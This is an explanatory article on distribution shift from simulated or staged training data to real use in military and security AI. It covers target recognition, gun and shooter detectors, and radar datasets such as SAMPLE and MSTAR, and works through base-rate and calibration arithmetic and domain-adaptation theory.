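# Distribution shift from simulation to reality in military and security AI, and the misclassification of real people and places

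## What is distribution shift, and why do security systems learn from simulated data?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it processes in use. It can affect any such system, but military and security systems are especially vulnerable because the things they are designed to detect (an enemy vehicle, a hidden gun, a person about to attack) are rare, secret or dangerous to film. Developers often make up for the lack of real examples with computer-generated ones or scenes acted out by volunteers. The resulting system may perform well on rendered tanks and staged robberies but poorly in real settings.

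### Classifiers, training sets and test sets

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A detector classifies each object it finds in an image and draws a box around it. The military version is called automatic target recognition (ATR), software that assigns objects in sensor data to military classes. The US Army is adapting one such tool for drones and plans a live flight test in Arizona, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. ATR can also use sensors other than cameras, and much of the research uses synthetic-aperture radar (SAR), an imaging radar that simulates a large antenna by moving. "Synthetic" refers to the antenna, so SAR data can be entirely real.

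Developers teach a program to tell a tank from a truck by using examples rather than written rules. They collect a training set, label each example with the right answer, and adjust the program's internal weights, possibly millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. They then run the program on examples they held back, the test set, to see whether it learned something general or merely memorised the training set. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, used a small collection of this kind at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. It contained 959 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, scraped from the web, with 360 for training, 150 for choosing the best version during training, and 449 for the test.

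The test and training photographs come from the same scraped collection, which is mostly close-ups. A high score is therefore good evidence that the system can classify close-up web photographs, but rather weak evidence that it can classify a dusty shape two kilometres from a drone.

The distribution of a data source is the mix of inputs it produces, including which vehicles appear, from which angles, in what weather and how often. Distribution shift occurs when the mix in use differs from the mix in training. The inputs may look different (covariate shift), the classes may become more or less common (label shift), or the same input should now get a different label (concept shift). An input unlike anything in the training data is called an out-of-distribution input. A plain classifier still has to put it in one of its classes, and may do so with high confidence. A system has good calibration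 if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, but a developer who checks this on the test set learns little about calibration on data from other sources.

*Synthetic Environments for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML)* (Rao, de Melo and Krim, 2021), a US Army meeting report, describes the similarity between training data and the data encountered in use as an important factor in performance, and the lack of representative data as the main bottleneck for military applications. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, finds that changes in weather, image quality or surroundings still degrade detectors. Even large foundation models, which are trained on very broad data, perform worse on unfamiliar material, especially in niche fields such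 as the military.

### Counting the errors

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of a class's members that a system flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the class. All three are easy to misread without the base rate, which is the share of all screened cases that belong to the class.

A hypothetical detector of military vehicles has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The table shows how its results change between a test set where half the vehicles are military and a road where one in a thousand is.

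| | Test set | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 10 of 1,000 | 999 of 99,900 |
| Base rate | 50% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 900 of 910 (99%) | 90 of 1,089 (8%) |

The detector still tells the two kinds of vehicle apart as well as before, but civilian vehicles trigger eleven of every twelve alarms on the road because there are so many of them. Distribution shift in the ordinary sense, where the vehicles also look different, adds to this problem.

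Studies of vehicles and drones mostly report mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall over many confidence thresholds and averages the result over the classes. According to *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025), it is the usual measure of how much performance drops between simulation and reality. It is useful for comparing two detectors on the same images, but it depends on the base rate in the test set, so it can't show how many false alarms a detector would produce on a real road or in a real crowd.

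### Four sources of artificial examples

The standard introduction to synthetic data for diplomats is *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It defines synthetic data as data that people generate artificially in the digital world, often with properties taken from an original dataset. This definition includes tables of air-quality readings and simulated network traffic. For images and other sensor data, synthetic data means training examples that a computer makes by rendering, by compositing or with a generative model. Staged recordings are a fourth source of training examples, but they differ from the other three because a computer doesn't generate them.

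To render an image, the developer places a 3D model in a virtual scene, and software computes the picture that a camera would take. Fokkinga and colleagues used models of their 15 vehicles in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and varied the viewpoint, the distance, the surface texture and the vehicle's tilt. The vehicle's position in the scene is already known, so nobody has to add the label and the box by hand. Infrared images can be simulated too. Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues, in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, list several projects that built infrared training sets with game engines or physics-based simulators.

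Compositing puts an artificial object into a real recording. Heslinga and colleagues did this for sonar threat recognition by inserting a small set of simulated objects into a large set of measured sonar images. The resulting images keep the real background and sensor noise, so only the object and the seam around it are artificial.

Generative models learn from existing images and produce new ones. The dominant type is currently the diffusion model. Its developers add noise to images and train a network to remove it, after which the network can turn pure noise into a new image. Off-the-shelf diffusion models can draw a generic armoured vehicle but have learned little about particular makes. Fokkinga and colleagues therefore tuned one of them, FLUX, separately for each of their 15 classes, using only 8 or 24 real photographs per class, and generated 150 new images of each. The images were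 realistic, but the model often did not follow the viewpoint in the prompt and produced a frontal or slightly angled view instead. The distribution of generated data may therefore differ from the one the developer asked for.

Staged data consists of real recordings of people acting out the behaviour that a system should detect. For example, a developer of a gun detector might film volunteers carrying replica weapons past security cameras, and lie detection researchers instruct volunteers to lie. The lighting, camera and people are real, but the recordings may lack whatever distinguishes a frightened or violent person from somebody following instructions.

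Datasets often mix these sources with ordinary recordings. Mantellassi's *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, the report of an October 2024 UNIDIR seminar, distinguishes fully synthetic sets, partially synthetic ones (in which artificial values replace some of the real ones) and hybrids that blend the two. Readers therefore learn very little from the statement that a system "uses synthetic data" unless it gives the proportions.

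### Why defence and security bodies use them

Nearly every account of why security systems learn from simulated data mentions the scarcity and secrecy of real data. Heslinga and colleagues write that armed forces restrict access to their data because it is sensitive, which leaves few examples of past operations and of threats. Deng adds that drones in service fly to carry out missions, so nobody uses them to photograph a vehicle from every angle in every light. Some events are too rare to record in quantity. Deng's example is people standing on roofs to escape a flood, whom a rescue drone should recognise. Nobody would stage other events, such as an armed attack in a station, just to film them.

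Labelling is the other large expense. Deng cites a 2020 survey of US Department of Defense staff in which only 13 per cent of active-duty personnel, and 32 per cent of civilians, said their agency had the systems to label data effectively. Of the active-duty personnel, 65 per cent said that warfighters spend more time looking for the right data than using it. These are staff opinions, not measurements, but they suggest that part of the shortage is organisational, with recordings that exist but are unlabelled and in the wrong place. Synthetic data avoids the labelling problem without solving it, and Deng warns that defence organisations cannot "engineer their way out" of the organisational problem.

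Privacy is one reason to use synthetic data when the subjects are people. Rao and colleagues say that one advantage of synthetic data is that it brings fewer procedural hurdles, such as the ethics permissions researchers need for biometric data.

Advocates claim many benefits for synthetic data. Deng lists more diverse datasets, exact control over the contents of each image, automatic labels, lower cost, shorter training cycles and the chance to correct a skewed collection by adding missing cases. He also considers synthetic data less open to tampering by an adversary than recordings from distant, uncontrolled places. Mantellassi reports the hope that allies could share synthetic datasets where secrecy prevents them from sharing real ones, and names identification, targeting and operational planning as the main military uses.

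Some of these claims are better supported than others. Rendering does label images automatically and produce them in large volumes. The privacy claim is weaker. Deng describes diffusion models as the least private of the image generators, and Mantellassi warns that outsiders might still identify people or sensitive details in a synthetic dataset. Synthetic data can also reproduce biases in the original data. The most important claim is that synthetic data improves performance on real inputs. In 2021, Rao and colleagues knew of individual successes but of no results that showed consistent improvement. Later experiments are more encouraging, mainly where developers add some real images.

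It is unclear how widely militaries use synthetic data. Deng called its use mostly experimental and exploratory in 2023, while Mantellassi, a year later, called synthetic data "increasingly prevalent" in the military domain. The seminar report also repeats an estimate that 60 per cent of all AI training data would be synthetic as of 2024, but that figure is a forecast by the consultancy Gartner for all industries combined, so it doesn't show how much synthetic data militaries use. AI Verse, which sells synthetic imagery, says that defence organisations operating in Ukraine use or test its product, though Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* adds that nobody has independently verified the claimed performance improvements.

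### Three gaps that people confuse

When a system fails on real people or places, commentators tend to blame "bad data", a term that covers three different problems. Later sections group the cases by these problems.

One kind of distribution shift is the gap between simulated and real data. Deng calls it the "reality gap" and describes it as subtle differences between synthetic data and the world, which sophisticated models learn to exploit. The sim-to-real gap is the resulting loss of performance when a system trained on simulated data is used on real data. This loss can stay hidden for a long time if the test data is also simulated. ADS's *Thales and Faculty evaluate synthetic data assurance for Defence AI*, a trade-body notice of an industry white paper, warns of models that perform well in controlled testing and then behave differently in deployment. Staged recordings, which use acted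 behaviour instead of rendered objects, also belong in this category.

Distribution shift can also occur between one place or sensor and another, without any simulation. Participants at the meeting that Rao and colleagues describe gave the example of a system that learns to recognize military vehicles against desert backgrounds and is then used where they appear among tropical vegetation. Deng writes that a high-flying drone's steep views may be largely irrelevant to a drone that flies low. He also describes a US Army Research Laboratory experiment in which a classifier did worst on images taken from directly overhead and improved as the camera angle became lower. The researchers thought this was probably because the classifier had been trained on pictures taken at ground level.

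Data also becomes outdated. Heslinga and colleagues note that the appearance of targets changes with technology and doctrine, so even a large dataset may not represent the next mission. For example, a vehicle may get an upgrade, fresh paint or different camouflage. Engineers call this change over time data drift. It affects places too, since a building's use can change while its roof looks the same from the air.

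A single system can suffer from all three, for instance if it learned from renderings of last decade's vehicles in another country's landscape. The remedies differ, since more realistic rendering doesn't help a system trained on real photographs of the wrong city. techUK (2026), a British trade body, advises its members that synthetic data should "cover the distribution your system will encounter, not an idealised version of it", and this applies equally to real data. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence is to train drone software on 500,000 hours of recordings from that war. Training on real footage would avoid the simulation gap, but the footage comes from one war in one landscape and will become outdated as both armies change their equipment.

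## Why does a category learned in simulation fail on real people and places?

A classifier learns whatever features separate the classes in its training set, and those features may not separate them elsewhere. This can happen with real footage of a different war as well as with renderings of an invented one. Simulation adds another problem because a designer must decide in advance what each class looks like.

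### Three shifts and a missing class

Let x be an input, such as an image of a person, and y its correct label, such as "attacker" or "civilian". The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of that image occurring with that label. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, write it as P(x∣y)P(y), where P(y) is how common a class is and P(x∣y) describes what its members look like. It also equals P(y∣x)P(x), where P(x) is how often an image occurs and P(y∣x) is the probability of each label given the image. The kinds of distribution shift differ in which of these factors changes between training and use.

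| | What changes | What stays the same | From a simulated village to a real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y∣x) | Dust, cheap cameras and local clothing change the images, but any given image deserves the same label in both places |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x∣y) | Attackers are half of the simulated figures and one in a thousand real people |
| Concept shift | P(y∣x) | P(x), in the pure case | A man with a rifle is an attacker in the simulation and a guard in the real village |
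| Missing class | The list of possible labels | | The simulation contains no aid workers |

Kouw and Loog give medical examples of distribution shift. A new MRI scanner produces different images of the same tissue than the old scanner did, which is covariate shift. A system trained on older patients may treat a certain blood pressure as normal when it would be a warning sign in a younger person, so the same reading needs a different label.

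These kinds of shift overlap in practice. Label shift also changes P(y∣x), since an ambiguous figure is less likely to be an attacker where attackers are rare. Statisticians distinguish it from concept shift because each class still looks the same, so a developer who knows the new base rate can correct for it with arithmetic. Pure covariate shift is a strong assumption. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) writes it as p_S(y∣x) = p_T(y∣x), where S is the source (the training data) and T is the target (the data in use). Some of the guarantees in the review depend on this assumption. For a simulation, it means assuming that the designer gave every figure the label it should have in reality.

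How much a class missing from training matters depends on the system's labels. If the only labels are "attacker" and "civilian", the system can still correctly label an aid worker as a civilian, even if it saw no aid workers in training. If it has a separate label for each role but none for aid workers, every label it could choose is wrong. Hofmeijer and colleagues list objects that never appeared in training among the factors that can strongly affect how well a detector trained on synthetic images works on real ones.

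Rendering more images of the same simulated village does not fix any of this. Training selects the classifier with the lowest average error on the training examples, so mistakes about a kind of person who never appears in them do not affect that average. Kouw and Loog cite a standard result that, with n training examples and probability 1 − δ, a classifier's true error exceeds its training error by at most √((log|H| + log(2/δ)) / 2n), where |H| is the number of classifiers that training could choose from. Using four times as many images halves that margin. But "true error" here means error on the distribution that produced the examples, so a million rendered frames give a very precise estimate of performance in the simulated village, not in a real one.

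### Labels by construction

The designer of a simulation first decides that a figure is an attacker and then has to make it look like one, whereas someone labeling a photograph looks at it first and then decides what it shows.

*Active shooter detection and robust tracking utilizing supplemental synthetic data* (Waite, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to track gunmen through the existing security cameras of schools, hospitals and shopping malls. Good footage of real shooters is scarce, so the researchers rendered most of their training images with the game engine Unreal. In one set of scenes, evacuees in a hospital head for the nearest exit while a shooter, who never fires, walks to a programmed destination. The designers gave the shooter an assault rifle "to differentiate them visually from the evacuees".

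In those scenes, everyone with a rifle is an attacker, because the only people in them are shooters and evacuees. A system trained on them cannot learn that police officers, guards and hunters carry rifles too. Some attackers carry no visible weapon, and seeing a rifle doesn't settle the legal question of whether someone is a combatant. More realistic graphics wouldn't help, because the fault is in the labels.

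A later set of scenes, in a school, a supermarket and a bank, is more varied. The shooter carries a handgun or a rifle, and the civilians come from a pool of randomly generated characters. Waite and colleagues also kept the label "shooter" on people whose gun was completely hidden, relying on what they already knew about the scene and on hints such as hunched shoulders. This makes sense for tracking, since a shooter is just as dangerous when the gun is out of view. But some training images therefore show a shooter with no visible gun, and the system can fit the label in those images only by using the body, the clothes or the surroundings.

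To reduce the false alarms this might cause, the system starts tracking a person only when a detected gun overlaps with a detected shooter, but after that it no longer needs to detect the gun. An armed police officer would presumably trigger tracking. Someone holding a phone might too, since a handgun on a security camera can look like a plain rectangle, similar to a smartphone, as Waite and colleagues note.

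Waite and colleagues tested 71 versions of the detector on 100 real images. The 26 versions that learned about shooters only from synthetic images reached a mean average precision of at most 0.20 for the shooter class, against 0.40 to 0.52 for the three that learned only from real ones. The labels alone can't explain this drop, because the rendered images also look different from real ones. Of the 42 versions trained on synthetic images and then real ones, only 6 beat the version trained on the same number of real images alone, though one of the six had the best shooter score of all, 0.61. These results are less favourable than the paper's claim that synthetic data followed by real data consistently beats real data alone. With so few test images, small differences between versions mean little.

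### Shortcuts in the training data

Classifiers also pick up features that have nothing to do with the category, unlike a rifle, which is at least relevant to whether someone is an attacker. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

Their simplest demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training set, every star is in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon is in one of the other two. A small neural network learns to sort these pictures correctly, along with new ones that follow the same pattern. When the shapes appear elsewhere, its performance falls to the level of guessing, because it learned position rather than shape. At least three rules fit the training set: shape, position, and the number of white pixels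 (the moons are smaller). All three give the same answers on a test set drawn from the same source, so testing on that set cannot show which rule the network uses.

The same thing happens with real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Larger datasets don't remove these shortcuts, because the same accidental link between object and background is present throughout the extra images.

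Simulated and staged security data offer a network many shortcuts because they show so few people. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata et al., 2020) uses 3,000 training images, of which 1,071 come from the video game *Watch Dogs 2*. The researchers recorded four sequences in which the camera circles the game's main character, then mirrored the images to double their number. Another 1,064 images came from clips of a man holding a handgun in a few poses in an indoor room. Over two thirds of the training images therefore show the same few people. A network could lower its training error by learning the character's coat or the room's wallpaper, although nobody has shown that the paper's network did so.

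*Unified Physical Threat Monitoring System Aided by Virtual Building Simulation* (2022) presents it as an advantage that one rendered character with a weapon can supply images from many angles and with many reflections. In the resulting images, the weapon varies far more than the person holding it.

Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues call the number of false positives that firearm detectors produce in new settings "unacceptable". They gave their own detector a second input, a stick-figure drawing of each person's pose. The drawing leaves out clothing, skin and background, which removes some shortcuts, but the detector then depends on realistic poses in training. They criticise another collection of security-camera images because its poses look unnatural for a real attack. It appears to be the one that *CCTV-Gun* (2023) describes, for which researchers hired people to walk through rooms with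 guns in a mock attack and added figures from the Unity game engine.

Rendering also leaves traces in synthetic images. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work showing that these images vary less than real ones in fine detail (their high-frequency components), probably because their textures are more limited. Waite and colleagues mention that the edges are unnaturally well defined, and they added blur and sensor noise to some of their images to disguise this.

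A visual artifact of synthetic images becomes a shortcut only if it is more common in one class than in another. If software renders both attackers and civilians, their sharp edges don't help to tell them apart, and the result is ordinary covariate shift. If a developer pastes rendered weapons into real photographs, the seam around the weapon appears only in the positive examples, and a detector can learn to recognize the seam instead of the weapon. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest one possible explanation for why a few real images improve synthetic training so much, which is that they partly correct shortcuts of this kind, but they call the question open.

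### What the base rate does to a good detector

Even without shortcuts, a low base rate can greatly reduce a detector's precision, as it did for the vehicle detector on the road. Unfamiliar appearances can reduce it further. Suppose that half of the figures in a simulated village are attackers, and that a detector finds 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. Precision is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)), where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate, so here it is 95 per cent. The table shows how the detector would perform in a real place where one person in 1,000 is an attacker, first with the same error rates and then with a false positive rate of 15 per cent, because the simulation did not include local clothing and farm tools.

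| Per 100,000 people | Simulated village | Real village, same error rates | Real village, unfamiliar clothing and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers present | 50,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Attackers flagged | 47,500 | 95 | 95 |
| Civilians flagged | 2,500 | 4,995 | 14,985 |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% | 0.6% |

Label shift alone reduces the share of flagged people who are attackers from 95 to 1.9 per cent. The detector classifies 95 per cent of all people correctly in both villages, so a developer who reports only overall accuracy would see no change. Covariate shift then triples the number of false alarms for each attacker found, from about 53 to about 158.

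Detecting more attackers would barely improve precision, which would be 2 per cent in the middle column even with perfect recall. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to just under 0.1 per cent, about a fiftieth of the rate in the simulation.

A developer who knows the real base rate can at least correct the confidence attached to each alarm. In the simulated village, the odds that any figure is an attacker are 1 to 1, and the odds for a flagged figure are 19 to 1. In the real village, the starting odds are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds for a flagged figure are 19 to 999, a probability of 1.9 per cent. This correction requires a trustworthy estimate of the proportion of attackers in a real population, which may not exist. It also assumes that each class looks as it did in training. With the unfamiliar clothing and tools, the correction would still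 give 1.9 per cent, three times the true probability.

### A limit on the error, and the term nobody can measure

In the example, the rise in false positives to 15 per cent is an assumption. A developer would like to know in advance how large the real error could be, using only labelled simulations and unlabelled real images. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit for classifiers with two classes:

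target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the share of simulated examples that the classifier gets wrong, which the developer can measure on held-back renderings.

The divergence compares simulated and real inputs without using labels. For any two classifiers that the training could have produced, it considers the difference between how often they disagree on simulated inputs and how often they disagree on real ones. The divergence is twice the largest such difference across all pairs, so half of it lies between 0 and 1. In the stars and moons example, a rule based on shape and a rule based on position agree on every training picture, so the training set gives no reason to prefer either, but they disagree on many pictures once the shapes have moved.

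The remaining term, λ, is the sum of source error and target error for the best joint classifier, the one that makes this sum smallest. If λ is large, no available classifier does well on both the source and the target.

The proof takes three steps:

1. A classifier's target error is at most the target error of the best joint classifier plus the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs.
2. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on source inputs by at most half the divergence.
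3. The disagreement on source inputs is at most the sum of their two source errors.

The limit is the sum of these terms. When the developer estimates the divergence from a finite number of images, the formula also needs an allowance for sampling error.

Ben-David and colleagues approximate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it does no better than chance, the estimate is near zero. If a network separates renderings from camera images without error, half the divergence is at its maximum of 1, and the limit does not rule out a detector that is wrong every time. The formula is more useful for seeing what the error depends on than for predicting it. Ben-David and colleagues also warn that the values they plot are not numerical substitutes for the true error.

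λ is the term that matters most for a category such as "attacker". Imagine a simulated village where half the people carry rifles and all of those are attackers, and a real one where half the people carry rifles and all of those are guards. Suppose also that the classifier sees only whether a person has a rifle. Its source error is zero, and so is the divergence, because the inputs match exactly. It still misclassifies half of the real village. That error shows up only in λ, which is one half, since a rule that flags rifles fails on half of the real people and a rule that flags nobody fails on half of the simulated ones.

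Calculating λ requires correct labels for real people, because it depends on how often a classifier misclassifies them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that estimating λ usually takes at least some labelled data from the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of these labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from another source.

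They could ignore λ in their own experiment, which sorted Amazon reviews of books, kitchenware and other products into positive and negative. Training on a more distant product category led to more errors, as the theory predicts, but λ was small because praise for a novel and praise for a frying pan share enough words for one classifier to handle both. There is no comparable reason to expect one rule to identify attackers both in a simulation and in an unfamiliar town.

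Some engineers try to reduce the divergence by training a network to produce internal features that look the same for both sources, but this can increase another term, the error of the best joint classifier. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a result in which a well-known method of this type made the features of the two sources more alike, but the best joint classifier built on them had a much higher error than one built on an ordinary pre-trained network.

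The theory also suggests that simulation stops being worthwhile once there are enough labelled real examples. In an illustration with values chosen to resemble those of the review experiment, Ben-David and colleagues calculate that 3,130 labelled target examples are enough to make any amount of source data counterproductive. The number would be different for images, but the same reasoning applies, because enough real labels can push the error below the lowest level a biased source can reach.

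### Wrong three times in four, at 90 per cent confidence

The best-known military example of overconfidence under shift comes from a US Air Force test. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior official for intelligence and surveillance, described the test in remarks that Defense One reported in December 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target recognition program first worked on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said its accuracy was maybe about 25 per cent, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

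The report mentions synthetic images as something researchers increasingly use when real ones are scarce, but does not say that this program learned from them. It therefore doesn't support citing the test as a failure of synthetic data, as people sometimes do. Simpson blamed "the wrong training data", but he described a change of sensor and viewing angle. The evidence is also thin because the report gives neither the number of images nor a definition of accuracy. The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the errors.

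A classifier can be highly confident in a wrong answer because of how it calculates confidence. A typical neural classifier computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest is the stated confidence. With two classes, a lead of 2.2 in the scores becomes 90 per cent. The lead reflects which side of a learned boundary the input falls on and how far from it. The calculation doesn't check whether the training set contained anything similar, so the classifier can place a missile seen from a new angle far on the wrong side of the boundary.

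Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by a constant. If there are two categories and one leads by 2.2, the model's confidence is 90 per cent. Dividing the scores by 2 cuts the lead to 1.1 and the confidence to 75 per cent. Developers normally choose the constant using held-back data from the training source, so it corrects overconfidence on that kind of data but may be far too small for data from elsewhere.

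Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested such repairs on 420 models and eight tasks, none of them military. The shifts were real, such as new hospital scanners and new locations. Models that started from a large pre-trained foundation model were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Including a small set of unrelated images (photographs of textures) when choosing the constant also lowered calibration error on shifted data for single models, though not for groups of models that average their answers. This improvement often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

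Better calibration, or a separate method for detecting that the inputs had changed, would have warned the Air Force's analysts but would not have identified the missiles. Temperature scaling, a calibration method, never changes which class has the highest score, so a perfectly recalibrated program would have reported about 25 per cent confidence and still been wrong three times in four.

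## How much accuracy is lost on vehicles, baggage and satellite images?

Unlike the Air Force test, laboratory tests can isolate the effect of a single change, such as training on simulated data. Researchers train one system on simulated images and another on real ones, then test both on the same real images. The difference in accuracy, called the sim-to-real gap, depends heavily on how closely the simulation matches the test images, and the radar experiments show this best.

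### A simulated twin for real radar images

Radar researchers share MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public collection of real images that an airborne radar recorded in the 1990s. The standard test uses ten types of vehicle, including tanks, troop carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers train models on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test them on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees.

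The US Air Force Research Laboratory's SAMPLE dataset (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) adds simulated counterparts to part of this collection. It has 1,345 pairs, 806 for training and 539 for testing, each with a real radar image and a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. The pairs cover ten vehicle types, five of them from the standard MSTAR test, and show each vehicle only from directions between 10 and 80 degrees. This leaves out the views from straight ahead and from the side, which may be the hardest.

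*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, an overview by the dataset's makers, explains how they matched the simulated images to the measured ones. They adjusted 3D models of the vehicles to fit photographs and notes from the original recording, and checked the position of hatches and equipment to within about 3 centimetres, the wavelength of the radar. With the vehicle's shape accounted for, any remaining difference would come from the simulation, for instance from its flat, empty ground or its lack of dents and dirt. This makes SAMPLE useful for studying the gap between simulated and measured images, but a poor guide to how large that gap would be in use, because nobody would have such detailed photographs of enemy vehicles.

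Even with this matching, a standard network trained only on the simulated half took what the makers call a "dramatic performance hit" on the real half. *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) then reported over 95 per cent accuracy on the real images after training only on simulated ones. The researchers altered the training images, changed how training penalises errors, and averaged the outputs of several networks. Guessing among ten classes would score about 10 per cent, so the problem looked close to solved.

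### What happened with a looser match

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) of Scalian DS, a French company that develops radar simulators, challenged that result in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*. They made two changes to SAMPLE's real test images.

Camus and his co-authors first went back to the unshifted real images. SAMPLE's makers had shifted each one so that the vehicle sat exactly where it sits in the simulated twin. Nobody could do this in the field, because picking the right twin requires knowing which vehicle is in the image. Camus's team also added real images of other T-72 tanks and BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles, equipped differently from the vehicles the 3D models copy.

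The table shows the average accuracy of single networks on real images, so the original SAMPLE figures are lower than the 95 per cent that Inkawhich and colleagues reached by averaging several networks. The last column shows results from a harder test, which used training images from Scalian's own simulator, MOCEM, and test images from MSTAR.

| Training method | Original SAMPLE test | Modified SAMPLE test | Modified test, random shifts in training | MOCEM to MSTAR, random shifts in training |
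|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 64% | 34% | 39% | 43% |
| Label smoothing, noise and dropout | 91% | 48% | 55% | 31% |
| Mixup, noise and dropout | 90% | 49% | 48% | 29% |
| Adversarial training, noise and dropout | 90% | 47% | 66% | 37% |
| Adversarial training alone | 77% | 40% | 48% | 54% |

The best accuracy fell from 91 to 49 per cent. It recovered to 66 per cent when the researchers also randomly shifted the simulated training images by up to five pixels in each direction, which suggests that networks had come to rely on the vehicle's exact position. The test changed the vehicles' position and introduced unfamiliar vehicles at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the loss.

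The modified test was still generous, because the 3D models behind three quarters of the simulated training images matched the real vehicles. For the MOCEM test, the researchers downloaded 3D models from the internet, as someone without access to the vehicles might. The simulated bulldozer's blade was raised, while the real one's was on the ground. The simulated truck was 40 centimetres too long, and several gun turrets pointed the wrong way. The test also covered all 360 degrees around each vehicle. The best published method reached 27 per cent accuracy, or 54 per cent with random shifts. Training had run smoothly in every case, so a developer without real test images would have seen no sign of a problem.

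The original SAMPLE test overstated accuracy and was also a poor guide to choosing a method. On that test, the combination of label smoothing (training the network towards slightly less than full certainty), added noise and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) beat the plain network by 27 points, but in the last column it is 12 points worse. A developer who relied on SAMPLE to choose a method could therefore have ended up with a less accurate network than one trained with no special method. Adversarial training, which disturbs each training image in the way most likely to cause an error, was unremarkable on SAMPLE but did best on the harder test.

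MSTAR has similar flaws, although all its images are real. Its standard training and test sets show the same vehicles at the same spots in the same landscape. *SAR Image Dataset of Military Ground Targets with Multiple Poses for ATR* reports that some methods classified MSTAR images well even when the targets were hidden, which suggests that models can use the background as a shortcut, like the hospital's metal token on an X-ray.

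Camus and colleagues trained a network on real MSTAR images that included only one version of the T-72 and one of the BMP-2. The network recognised 93 per cent of T-72 images showing the version it was trained on, but 72 per cent of those showing other versions. For the BMP-2, the figure fell from 80 to 68 per cent. A few differences in equipment caused these drops, with no simulation involved. The usual comparison, in which a network trained on real data scores 95 per cent or more, therefore overstates the accuracy lost to simulation, because that network is trained on images of the same vehicles used in the test.

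In *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, SAMPLE's makers Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio have since added the rest of the public MSTAR images and defined experiments that measure more than accuracy. They argue that a recognition system must also cope with confusing objects that belong to none of its classes.

### Radar results up to August 2026

The Scalian team's own method combined adversarial training with domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulated background, noise and resolution. It reached 75 per cent accuracy on MSTAR in 2022, though accuracy for individual classes ranged from 48 per cent for a scout car to 96 per cent for a howitzer.

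*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compares MOCEM with a newer simulator, Salsa. MOCEM searches a 3D model for shapes that return strong echoes, such as plates and corners, and calculates each echo with a formula. Salsa traces rays as they bounce off the vehicle. The researchers used the same ready-made 3D models, surface materials and training method for both. They tested on the MSTAR images taken at 15 degrees, from all directions, including the extra versions of the T-72 and BMP-2.

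Training on MOCEM images gave 80.6 per cent, training on Salsa images 86.4 per cent, and training on both 87.9 per cent. The choice of simulator made a difference of almost 6 points, even though a person would find it hard to tell either simulator's images from real ones. How realistic an image looks is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is for training.

The remaining errors are concentrated in one pair of vehicles. The combined system recognised 76 per cent of T-72 images and labelled 20 per cent as the T-62, an older tank of similar size. The T-72 figure was about the same as in 2022, although average accuracy over all vehicles had risen by more than 12 percentage points. If either name were accepted for both tanks, overall accuracy would rise to 92 per cent.

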